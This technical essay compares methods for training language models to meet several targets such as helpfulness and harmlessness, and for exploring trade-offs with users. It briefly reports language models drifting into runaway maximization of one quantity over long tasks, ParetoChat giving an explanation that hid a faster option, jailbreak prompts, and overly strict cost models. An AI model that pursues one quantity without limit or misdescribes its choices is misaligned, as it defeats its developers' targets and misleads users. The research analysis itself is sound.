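Targets can be easy to meet on average but impossible to meet on particular prompts. Suppose that for 90 of every 100 prompts, the model can write a reply that scores 80 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The other ten ask for something dangerous, and the model can either help (90 for helpfulness, 20 for harmlessness) or refuse (10 and 95). If it refuses all ten, its averages are 73 and 81.5, which are above the running example's targets of 65 and 68, even though no reply to any of those ten prompts meets both targets. If every prompt did have a reply that met both targets, a model that gave those replies would also meet the targets on average.

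For requests like these, a helpfulness target is the wrong requirement, and a developer might set different targets for different kinds of prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) does this for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's probability of refusing must be above one level for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe one. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, which can be large where the target is hard to meet and small elsewhere. Among the worst 5% of cases, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when the targets applied only to averages. In one test, the model refused all the unsafe prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With methods that used averages, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate.

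In a second task, which involved ranking search results, the researchers set a stricter target for the average, but the large misses remained. Training mostly improved cases that were already fine.

They also allowed the targets for individual prompts to be lowered, with a penalty for each reduction. This kept the model closer to the helpful model it was meant to resemble, but on another safety test the share of harmless replies fell from 96% to 77%, and to 60% when they halved the penalty. One would expect safety to fall when helpfulness is the objective and the penalty for lowering a safety target is modest.

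Separate multipliers can also show where the conflicts are, which a single multiplier for the average cannot. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) assigns a separate multiplier to each situation an agent can face, and reports that the multiplier grows without limit exactly where the requirement is impossible to meet. In practice, a developer has to use a finite cut-off. They could sort the training prompts by multiplier and read the top few hundred. Some of these will be wrongly labelled, since Ramirez and colleagues find that such examples also tend to get large multipliers.

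(A language model that takes target scores as an input can fail for yet another reason, which is that it never saw that combination of scores in training.)

### Who should decide what gives way

Software can make this decision without anybody noticing. *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately gives it to a language model, to depend less on experts. The model reads an optimization problem, assigns each constraint an importance between 0 and 1, and suggests how far each may be loosened or tightened. This may be reasonable for a technical problem whose solution somebody can check, but it is a poor way to handle conflicts between a model's own values, because the model would be deciding which requirements on its behaviour to weaken.

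The people who set the targets should hear about the conflict first, and before the model is released. They need to know what the alternatives are and how far each falls short, not just that the targets are infeasible. In the running example, they could keep 80 for harmlessness and accept 60 for helpfulness (D), keep 80 for helpfulness and accept 62 for harmlessness (B), or miss both by less (C). They may then prefer to revise the targets, perhaps after using the program to try out several, or to spend more on training in the hope of a better policy.

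Who should choose which target to miss depends on who is affected by missing it. A company can decide how long its chatbot's replies should be, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether a court's risk scores should be calibrated or balanced, since that affects defendants who have no say in its choices. A court or legislature should make that decision, and the company should supply the figures.

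Nobody can consult a developer mid-conversation, so for single prompts the developer must decide in advance which value comes first. The user can still make some choices. If a full answer won't fit the length the user asked for, the model can let the user choose between a short version and a long one, because only the user is affected. It should not let the user waive a target that protects other people. The model should always tell the user when it has left something out. *Every Sample Counts* includes a small example of how to train this, in which a model has to recognize that it lacks the tool a request needs and tell the user instead of inventing an answer.

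## Making a language model meet its targets

Once a developer has targets that some policy can meet, they must produce such a policy. The developer can enforce the targets during training, apply them while the model writes, or state them in the prompt. The first two approaches mostly amount to using a weighted sum, because when targets apply to averages, the right multipliers serve as the weights. The methods differ in how they find those multipliers and in what happens after the model reaches a target.

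### Raising the weight on a missed target

Most later methods start from Safe RLHF, which the PKU-Alignment team at Peking University published in 2023. The team trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then maximized helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero, a cap the developer chooses. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating a weight $\lambda$. The policy update improves helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. The other update raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the cap and lowers it when the cost is below.

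A cap of zero on a cost score is useful only if zero has a fixed meaning, and comparisons between replies don't give it one. Safe RLHF therefore also has people label single replies as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns to give safe replies a negative cost and unsafe ones a positive cost. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, a safe reply loses two comparisons with an even safer one for every label it gets. The comparisons raise its cost while the label lowers it, and the best compromise is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

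The example is one-sided, because comparisons with truly harmful replies would lower the cost again. Still, the cost model seems far too strict. It rated only 94 of 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. A developer who relied on it would enforce a much stricter target than intended.

A small example shows why these alternating steps can circle around a solution without settling on it. Let $x$ be how much more cautious the policy is than the target requires, and $y$ how far the multiplier is above its correct value. A high multiplier makes the policy more cautious, and an over-cautious policy brings the multiplier down:

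$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t$$

Both should end at zero, but $x^2 + y^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$ every round, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the distance from the solution is 145 times as large after 1,000 rounds. Li and colleagues use a similar example to explain why the standard guarantees cover only an average over all the rounds of training. Those guarantees are little help to a developer who releases the model from the last round.

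Their optimistic primal-dual method adds a trial step to each round to predict the next policy and multiplier. The algorithm then goes back and takes the real step, updating the policy using the predicted multiplier and the multiplier using the predicted policy. In the example above, this shrinks the distance to less than 1% of its starting value in 1,000 rounds. The method requires a second policy update in every round.

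The example exaggerates the problem because it leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Even a small penalty would damp the swings in this example if the steps were small enough. With a neural network, this damping is not guaranteed, and how close the optimistic method comes to the solution depends on errors in the estimates and on which policies the network can represent.

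### Penalties that stop at the target

Pandit and colleagues replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the cap. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

where $r$ is helpfulness, $c$ is cost and $d$ is the cap. The penalty is goal programming's unwanted deviation multiplied by a weight. With a floor on harmlessness instead of a cap on harm, it would be the shortfall $n_i$.

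With a one-sided penalty, the developer only has to overestimate the multiplier, which is much easier than getting it right. In the earlier example of a model that chooses between a direct and a cautious reply, a floor of 0.6 on average harmlessness had a multiplier of 1.41. If the developer guessed too high and gave harmlessness an ordinary weight of 3, the average would rise to 0.88, and the model would lose more helpfulness than the floor requires. A one-sided penalty of 3, or any other penalty above 1.41, raises the average only to 0.6, because extra caution earns nothing above the floor. A penalty of 1 is too weak, and harmlessness only reaches 0.5.

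Pandit and colleagues prove a cruder bound. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy exceeds the cap by at most $\varepsilon$. A policy that exceeded it by more would have a total below zero, while any policy that respects the cap has a total of at least zero. The bound is loose in practice. With helpfulness scores up to 10 and a penalty of 30, it allows an excess of 0.33 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

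In one of the paper's tests, a penalty of 30 kept every reply on the safe side of the cut-off but made many replies much less helpful. In theory, the penalty should have stopped acting once the average reached the cap, but training moves in noisy steps, so a large penalty can push the policy well past the cap before it switches off. When the penalty instead varied between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, remained unsafe.

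In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe replies and Safe RLHF gave 22, as classified by CS-RLHF's own cost model. That model also supplied the training signal, so the human comparisons are better evidence. But they don't show that the one-sided penalty helped, because CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, which learns only from safe and unsafe labels. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

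### Weights that follow the gap

A multiplier in Safe RLHF can fall to zero when the model has room to spare. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, use a gentler rule. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. It had four rewards, for a correct verdict, a productive discussion, efficiency and the right format, with targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.99. Every five training steps, the algorithm compares each reward's recent average $\bar R_k$ with its target $\rho_k$ and calculates

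$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,\big(1 + a\,(\rho_k - \bar R_k)\big)$$

where $a$ is 0.5 if the reward is below its target and 0.1 if it is above. The new weight is 30% of the old weight plus 70% of $\tilde w_k$, and it has to stay within fixed limits.

Suppose the reward for correct verdicts stays at 0.75, which is 0.2 below target. Its weight starts at 5, grows by 7% per update, and is close to its upper limit of 10 after about ten updates. Weights fall far more slowly. The format reward can exceed its target by at most 0.01, so its weight falls by at most 0.07% per update. Nearly all the rebalancing therefore comes from raising the weights on missed targets. The targets are used to adjust the weights, but no weight can fall below 1, so the model still earns reward for improving beyond a target.

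Replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones raised the judge's accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, two tests of how well a model picks the better of two answers. Qian and colleagues don't report whether the four rewards reached their targets. They also don't compare a range of fixed weights, one of which might have done as well.

A developer might prefer to train directly on a curved utility or an achievement function. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried four nonlinear ways of combining objectives and could not get any of them to work well. They trained agents to control simulated robots and similar systems rather than training language models, but they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that Safe RLHF also uses. PPO relies on each action's advantage,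 which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation, and limits how far one update can change an action's probability.

One attempt added the gap between a target return and the expected return to the advantage. The gap is the same for every action in a given situation, so it contains no information about which action to take. If two actions have advantages of 1 and −1 and the gap is 5, their advantages become 6 and 4. Both are now positive, so PPO raises the probability of whichever action the agent tried.

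The other three attempts failed. A smooth version of the maximum either put almost all the weight on one objective or behaved like a plain sum, depending on its setting. Giving an objective more weight as it approached its worst level magnified small errors in the estimates. A hybrid that switched between linear and nonlinear formulas changed the weights too abruptly.

Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that PPO's limits on updates don't suit weights that shift with the data. They give no figures for these attempts, and JudgePanel is a counterexample, since its weights also depend on the data but change gradually and within limits. There is a similar way to train on a utility $U$ of the average scores. A small change in the policy changes $U$ by

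$$dU = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial R_i}\, dR_i$$

which is a weighted sum. The developer can calculate the weights $\partial U/\partial R_i$ from recent averages, keep them fixed for several updates, and then recalculate them. In between, the algorithm is training on an ordinary weighted sum. An achievement function would need some smoothing, because it puts nearly all the weight on whichever value has the smallest surplus, and the weights would jump whenever that changed.

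### Meeting targets while the model writes

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, changes how the model picks each token, or word fragment. At every step it takes ten likely next tokens. For each one, a model completes the reply, and reward models score the result on every value. SITAlign then calculates a multiplier for each threshold and shifts the probabilities towards tokens with a high weighted total score. This requires much more computation for every word.

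The argument for a threshold rests on the earlier finding that GPT-4 judged over 90% of replies scoring at least −12 to be harmless. For the main comparison, the researchers set the threshold so that SITAlign's replies beat or tied with the baseline model's on harmlessness half the time. GPT-4 also compared the replies for helpfulness, and on prompts from a safety dataset, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted sum while the model writes. But MOD scored higher on harmlessness.

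Each method did better on one value, as expected of two points on the same Pareto front. With less weight on harmlessness, MOD would probably have become more helpful and less harmless, but the paper reports no range of weights for it. The result therefore shows only that one threshold produced a more helpful model than one weighting, which isn't enough to conclude that thresholds are better than weights. GPT-4 was also the only judge, both here and in the test that motivated the threshold. The threshold applies to the expected score at each step, so individual replies can still fall below it.

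SITAlign approximates the multiplier because solving for it exactly at every token would take too long, and the approximation raises another doubt. Suppose the candidate tokens lead to harmlessness scores that average −14, with a standard deviation of 2, and are unrelated to helpfulness. With a threshold of −12 and a penalty weight of 1, the multiplier should be the gap between the average and the threshold divided by the variance, or 2/4 = 0.5. The paper's formula divides the gap by the average squared score instead, which is 200, and gives 0.01. That would raise the average by 0.04 points when it needs to rise by 2. The formula's result also changes if the same constant is added to every score and to the threshold, which should make no difference.

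This may not have affected the comparison much, because the researchers chose the threshold by looking at the results it gave. But it matters to a developer who expects a threshold of −12 to produce a score of −12. It also makes another of the paper's results harder to interpret. As the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off. They take this as a sign that a threshold is sufficient, but the method may have been unable to push the score any higher.

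Finding one multiplier in advance takes less computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LARA. The developer samples several replies to each of a small set of prompts and scores them for helpfulness and harmfulness. Reweighting these samples gives an estimate of the policy's average harmfulness at any multiplier, without generating new text. This average never rises as the multiplier grows, so the developer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range. In the two-reply case, a search between 0 and 2 starts at 1, where harmlessness is 0.5, below the floor of 0.6. At 1.5 it is 0.62, so the right value lies between 1 and 1.5, and further halving narrows the range to 1.41.

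When a user sends a prompt, the model writes several replies, and the system returns the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost. The theory instead draws replies at random with adjusted probabilities. In the two-reply case, a multiplier of 1.41 makes the cautious reply always outscore the direct one, so with ten replies to choose from, the system returns a cautious one 99.9% of the time, and average harmlessness is 0.999 instead of 0.6. Real models write more varied replies, and in the paper's tests on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, the calculated multiplier did put the average cost close to the cap.

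With the Llama model, LARA achieved the best trade-off among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better than all of them. Learned reward and cost models produced those scores. When GPT-4o-mini graded the replies instead, changing the multiplier made almost no difference to the ratings. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it merges the two into a general impression of quality. If they are right, a developer can't use such a judge to check whether two separate targets have been met. But the same pattern would appear if the lower cost scores reflected little real change in the replies, and the paper has no human ratings that could show which explanation is right.

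### Asking for a score or a level

SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, and Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, put the desired scores in the prompt. The developer scores many existing replies on each value, adds the scores to the prompts, and trains the model to reproduce the replies. A user can then ask for a helpfulness of 66 and a harmlessness of 70, and the model imitates replies that had those scores. One model can therefore serve many targets, and nobody has to find a multiplier. However, each requested score works as an exact target rather than a minimum, so the model will aim for a harmlessness of 70 even when it could reach 80 with no loss of helpfulness.

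If no reply in the training data scored 80 on both values, the model was never trained on a request for that combination. It may combine what it learned about each score, follow one number and ignore the other, or write something that only resembles high-scoring text. The user can't tell which happened without scoring the reply. A developer can restrict requests to combinations close to those in the data. Rewards-in-Context also adds to the data by having the trained model write new replies and keeping those near the Pareto front for further training.

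Models can also fail to follow requests that are well within the range of the training data. Ambadkar and colleagues report that policies that take weights as an input often settle on one safe, average behaviour whatever the weights are. To fix this, they compare the policy's behaviour under two slightly different requests and penalize the policy if the change in behaviour doesn't match the change in the request. For a language model, a developer can at least check for the problem by varying the requested score and plotting the measured score against it.

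Another method is to tell the model in words to keep a quantity at a set level. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on text versions of tasks inspired by biology and economics. Some tasks call for homeostasis, in which several quantities each have a target and too much is undesirable. In *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the runaway maximization familiar from reinforcement learning also occurs in language models, and a follow-up post, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, describes it as occasional. Over long tasks, models that had to balance several quantities sometimes switched to maximizing one of them without limit.

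Even a rare switch matters if the model doesn't recover from it. With a chance of one in 1,000 at each step, 63% of runs would go wrong within 1,000 steps. Success in a short conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model will hold a target through a long task. It is less clear why the switch happens. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so a model that has increased a quantity several times may increase it again for that reason alone, and the log would look the same as if it were trying to maximize.

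### What to measure before calling a target met

An average above the target on a sample of prompts can be luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting some prompts aside before training. After training, their method, HC-RLHF, calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

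Here $\bar c$ is the average cost on the $m$ prompts set aside, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $\delta$ is the risk of error the developer accepts. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. If $U$ is no higher than the cap, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. Training uses a stricter cap than the real one to make a pass more likely.

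For a floor, the developer subtracts the margin instead of adding it. Suppose policy C averages 66 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness on 400 fresh prompts, and both scores have a standard deviation of 15. The margin is 1.65 × 15/20, or about 1.2 points. C passes on harmlessness, with a lower bound of 68.8 against a target of 68, but fails on helpfulness, with 64.8 against 65. With the same averages on 1,000 prompts, C would pass on both.

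The 5% risk applies to one test of one model. If a developer tests 20 models that all fall just short of the target, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A developer who plans 20 tests would therefore need 99.75% confidence in each to keep the overall risk at 5%. The guarantee also covers only the cost model's scores, not harm itself. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that give a score of zero its meaning in Safe RLHF, so an average cost below zero doesn't by itself mean that the replies are safe. People still need to judge a sample of the new model's replies, especially those that score close to the target level.

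Even with a bound on the average, the developer knows little about single replies. If at most 1% of replies may fall below 68 for harmlessness, the developer has to count the failures. After 299 fresh replies with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Being equally confident that it is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 replies with no failures. Searching for very rare failures with adversarial prompts is more practical than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

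The developer should report results on adversarial prompts separately. If 95% of prompts are ordinary and the replies score 72 for harmlessness, while the other 5% are jailbreak attempts and the replies score 10, the average is 68.9 and the model meets its target. The developer should test the whole system that people will use, including any step that picks the best of several replies, and score the replies with a judge that played no part in training. A test of an agent should last as long as the agent's real tasks and record each quantity over time, since an average over the whole run can hide a drift that begins near the end.

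## Exploring the Pareto front with a user

A model can meet every target and still disappoint the developer who set them. A developer who insisted on 68 for harmlessness may read the replies and decide that 62 would have been fine and that they would rather have had more helpfulness. Whether a level is worth insisting on depends on how much of the other values must be given up to reach it, and people don't know that until they have seen some alternatives.

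Interactive methods let people state their preferences a little at a time. A program shows a result, the user reacts, and the program looks for another. Ceyhan recalls that in the 1990s the decision researchers Korhonen and Wallenius noticed that people using such methods return to options they had discarded, make mistakes, and form preferences they didn't have at the start. Users also tend to stop after a few rounds, which could mean that they are satisfied or just tired.

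### Levels, classes and small steps

In the reference-point loop, the user states a level for each value, and the program uses an achievement function to find an undominated policy near those levels. Suppose the user asks for 80 on both values in the table of six policies. The program returns C, with 66 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness. The user learns that no policy reaches 80 on both, so they lower the harmlessness level to 65 and keep helpfulness at 80. The program then returns B, which is 14 points more helpful than C and 8 points less harmless. If the loss in harmlessness is too large, the user changes the levels again.

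Some versions show several results per round. The version in DESDEO, an open-source package, also tries shifting the target level for each objective in turn. Raising the helpfulness level from 80 to 97 gives B, and raising the harmlessness level to 97 gives D, so the user would see C with its neighbours on either side.

NIMBUS starts from one result and asks the user to sort the values into classes: improve, improve up to a level, keep, allow to get worse, or change freely. A user looking at C might ask to improve helpfulness and let harmlessness fall as far as 60, which leads to B. If the user asks for more helpfulness with no loss of harmlessness, NIMBUS can only return C again, because C is undominated. Users therefore have to say what they would give up, but not the rate at which they would trade one value for another.

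That can be hard for people who feel losses more strongly than gains, since every move along the front makes something worse. NAUTILUS avoids such moves by starting from a poor point, such as 40 for both values, and improving everything at every step. Suppose the user's first step leads to 50 for helpfulness and 55 for harmlessness. No policy in the table has exactly these scores, but they are the minimum the user has secured so far. The program shows that the user can still reach up to 80 for helpfulness or up to 84 for harmlessness. A and E are out of reach because each scores only 40 on one value. A next step to (65, 60) would rule out D, and a step to (55, 65) would rule out B.

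A NAUTILUS user never accepts a lower score, but loses options as the search proceeds. If the program doesn't clearly show the shrinking ranges of scores still reachable, it hides the trade-off instead of making it easier to face.

### Asking in plain words

All these methods require the user to supply numbers or classes. Ceyhan developed ParetoChat at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway for people who would rather describe what they want in words. A language model translates each request into weights, an order of priority, target levels or bounds. An ordinary optimization program then searches for a solution, and the language model presents the result and explains how it interpreted the request.

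In a sample session, the user was choosing among 14 delivery plans without having seen the list. The user first asked ParetoChat to balance cost and delivery time equally, so it used equal weights and found a plan that cost €9,000 and took 36 minutes per order. The user then asked for something around 30 minutes. ParetoChat treated this as a target level and offered a plan that took 34 minutes and cost €25,000. The user found that too expensive and asked for something in between. ParetoChat limited the search to the range between the two plans and found one that took 35 minutes and cost €14,000, which the user saved.

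The "equal" balance depended on which plans were included. The program had rescaled each objective by its range, which was €5,000 to €101,000 for cost and 30 to 50 minutes for time. Equal weights therefore valued a minute at €96,000/20, or €4,800. Most of the cost range came from two plans that cost €100,000 or more. Without them, a minute would have been worth €1,250, and the balanced plan would have been a 38-minute one costing €6,000.

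One of those two expensive plans had a delivery time of exactly 30 minutes. ParetoChat did not offer it, even though, according to its explanation, it had looked for a time as close as possible to 30. Ceyhan defends the choice because the user had asked for balance, and most users would probably agree. But anyone who believed the explanation would have concluded that no plan was faster than 34 minutes.

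Another risk is that a request for something "in between" may return a dominated option. If a user of the table asks for a harmlessness score between 40 and 60, this excludes B, which scores 62, and the program may return F, which B beats on both values. Ceyhan accepts this risk because such requests help people concentrate on one part of the front, and users can ask whether anything dominates the result.

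Ceyhan also compared ParetoChat with the DESDEO versions of NIMBUS and the reference-point method, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate users. The simulated user had no access to the formula for its preferences, but it could get the value of any solution that a method showed it. The main task was to fill a knapsack of limited capacity with items that score on several objectives. The table gives the average gap between the solution the simulated user chose and the best one, as a percentage of the distance between the best and worst solutions on the front. The number of solutions the simulated user looked at is in brackets.

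| Objectives and hidden preferences | ParetoChat | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, weighted sum | 0.8% (5) | 1.0% (14) | 2.8% (13) |
| 3, weighted sum | 4.2% (6) | 6.4% (18) | 1.6% (18) |
| 4, weighted sum | 6.5% (6) | 6.2% (15) | 1.6% (20) |
| 2, diminishing returns | 0.7% (7) | 0.2% (19) | 0.1% (15) |
| 3, diminishing returns | 3.3% (7) | 1.5% (21) | 0.7% (25) |
| 4, diminishing returns | 3.4% (5) | 2.5% (16) | 1.2% (22) |

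ParetoChat needed far fewer solutions than the other two methods, partly because it shows one result per request while they can show several. All three took about the same number of requests. With three or four objectives, ParetoChat was clearly worse than the reference-point method. When Ceyhan told the simulated user to continue for at least 15 rounds, the gap for three objectives and a weighted sum fell from 4.2% to 1.7%, so some of the difference comes from stopping early rather than from misunderstanding the user.

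All three methods would do worse with real people, who can't assign an exact value to each solution. Few would sit through 15 rounds.

In a test on past delivery data, ParetoChat made mistakes in translating a user's requests into optimization settings. The user asked it to minimize the total delivery delay for 449 orders, and it put a weight of 0.8 on delay, which gave 288 minutes. When asked to go lower and find the minimum, it repeated the same weights. On a third attempt, it raised the weight to 0.9 and got 285 minutes. ParetoChat used the lexicographic method, which puts one objective strictly first, only after the user named it. The result was again 285 minutes, with a longer pickup delay than before.

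The mistake made a difference of three minutes in that case. It could matter much more if a developer asked for the lowest possible rate of dangerous replies and the program used a large weight instead without flagging the change. But ParetoChat displays the weights it chooses, so a user who understands them can correct them.

### Many policies from a few training runs

A user can explore the Pareto front only if each new result arrives quickly. An optimization program can find a new delivery plan in seconds, but a new language model policy normally requires another training run. In the experiments in *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 450 GPU hours for each set of weights.

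Model merging needs only one run per value. Developers train one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then average their parameters:

$$\theta = w\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

Any $w$ between 0 and 1 gives a usable model without further training. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, takes this approach. The merged model is a new policy, unlike a mixture that sends some conversations to each model, and its scores can be higher or lower than the average of the scores of the models it merges.

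The evidence on merging is mixed. Gu and colleagues used hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores lies below at least one of the models (higher is better). Merged models scored 0.36, close to the 0.38 of models trained separately for each set of weights. In *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026), merging did far worse, scoring 0.75 against 3.76 for separate training (the two papers' scales are not comparable). Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because their model had only half a billion parameters and their training budget was small.

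Another approach is to train one model that takes the weights as an input. During training, the developer varies the weights and rewards the model according to the weights it was given. A user can then change them from one request to the next. However, Ambadkar and colleagues found that the model may ignore them. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies that take weights as an input on simulated city planning, and found that hypervolume alone missed some failures. A policy can produce a good range of outcomes and still match them poorly to the weights people asked for. They also measure how consistently the outcomes follow the stated weights, and what share of a policy's own outcomes are undominated. A developer can run both checks on a language model before letting users set the weights.

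### Why equal steps in weight are not equal steps in behaviour

Moving a slider for the weight may also have no effect over most of its range and then cause a large, sudden change. In the table of six policies, the choice changes only three times as the weight on helpfulness goes from 0 to 1.

Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model makes the changes gradual but not even. If the weights on two scores are $w$ and $1-w$, the formula for the best policy implies that, for any one prompt,

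$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[r_1 - r_2] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)}{\tau}$$

The variance is over the replies the policy might give, and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. Behaviour therefore changes fastest when the policy's probability is split fairly evenly between replies that serve different values. In the model that chooses between a direct and a cautious reply, with $\tau = 0.1$, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.3 increases the share of direct replies from almost nothing to 2%. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 increases that share from 12% to 50%.

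SURF corrects the slider by choosing weights that produce evenly spaced behaviour. In the two-reply case, shares of 25%, 50% and 75% require weights of 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555. For a real model, nobody knows this relationship in advance, so SURF estimates it. It trains a model briefly at each of several evenly spaced weights and measures the distance between the scores of neighbouring models. The running total of these distances gives each weight's position along the front. SURF then picks new weights whose estimated positions are equally spaced, continues training from the existing models, and repeats the process.

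Jiang, Huang and Chen tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the original. The largest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with SURF, for the same amount of training, although this ratio varied a lot between batches of prompts. SURF also raised the hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03.

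Evenly spaced models are useful only if they also perform well. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure, merged models were spaced almost perfectly but fell short of the front. The distances between models, like weights, depend on the units of the scores. SURF's guarantees cover two values, and its usual form can't reach unsupported policies because it still uses a weighted sum.

ParetoHqD selects training data by representing a preference as a direction instead of using a weighted sum. For equal preferences in the table, the line runs from the best available scores (90, 92) towards (65, 66), the point halfway between the worst and the best. C lies 2 points from this line, while B and D are 14 and 16 points away, so the rule selects C, which no weights select. F, a dominated option, is only 3 points from the line, so it is important to remove dominated options first.

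The method applies this rule to replies instead of policies. It scores a large dataset, keeps the undominated replies and the next few layers, and fine-tunes the model on the 100 replies nearest the line. A second round uses 50 replies written by models from the first round. Eleven settings took 56 GPU hours, and an additional one takes less than one hour, so a user who asked for a setting between two of these could have it the same day. But the developer has to store a separate model for every setting.

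ParetoHqD reached a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the best of the five other methods tested. Its replies broke down into repetition or a few stray words 7% of the time, compared with 31% to 50% for four of the other methods. Nearly all of this improvement seems to come from training on a few good replies, not from avoiding weighted sums, which Gu and colleagues blame for the breakdowns. In their control experiment, which used weighted sums to choose an equally small training set, 6.7% of replies broke down, compared with 6.1% for the first round of ParetoHqD.

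Another reason for caution is that the method compares replies to different prompts, so a good reply to an easy question can dominate the best possible reply to a hard one. The selected data may therefore contain few of the prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

### Sliders in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy has the longest record of people exploring a Pareto front in practice. A treatment plan must give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. Planners traditionally gave each objective a weight, ran the optimizer, looked at the doses and adjusted the weights. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) points out that the physician often first saw the doses when asked to approve the plan, after the planner had settled most of the trade-offs.

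With navigation, the software first computes a collection of undominated plans. *Advantages and limitations of navigation-based multicriteria optimization* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes $3N+1$ plans for $N$ objectives and gives each objective a slider. Moving one slider blends the plans, updates the doses on screen and changes the range still available on the other sliders. The planner can also lock a limit so that later moves cannot break it. Howard and colleagues first locked the limits for the spinal cord and brainstem, then those for the main tumour regions, and finally lowered the dose to the muscles used in swallowing. In effect, they set target levels for the most important objectives and explored the rest.

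Navigation can save planners a lot of time. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, He, Gao and colleagues (2024) planned treatment for 30 patients with stomach cancer both conventionally and by navigation. With navigation, planners' median working time fell from 91 to 37 minutes, not counting the computer's time generating the plans. The kidneys and spinal cord received less radiation, but the dose across the tumour region was slightly less even. One planner made all the conventional plans and another made all the navigated ones, so some of the difference may be due to the planners.

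Howard and colleagues found similar gains and drawbacks in ten patients with throat cancer. Navigation lowered the average dose to the swallowing muscles by 2.0 to 3.4 gray, the unit of radiation dose. Three of the ten plans fell slightly below the coverage target for the lowest-dose region, while all the conventional plans had met it. Regenerating the collection from identical settings produced different plans.

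It is less clear whether people like what they choose. Müller and colleagues had physicians navigate plans for 22 patients, which took an average of 10 minutes for prostate cases and 16 for brain tumours. Two weeks later, the physicians compared these plans with ones dosimetrists had made, without knowing which was which. They preferred the dosimetrists' plans in 12 cases and their own in five. The difference was not statistically significant, and a physician who had not taken part slightly preferred the navigated prostate plans. The dosimetrists had also used multicriteria software, so the study bears on who should use the sliders, not on whether to provide them. The result still gives some reason to let users return to a choice later and compare it blind with an alternative.

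Experience seems to matter more for choosing among trade-offs than for the technical work. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had two specialists rate plans that novices had made with such software, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans*. But *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that results vary with the physician who navigates, and that choosing among so many trade-offs is hard for people who have rarely done it.

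Speed is no longer much of an obstacle in this field. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto-optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces 81 brain treatment plans in 2 to 40 seconds on one graphics processor, so a physician could explore them while the patient waits.

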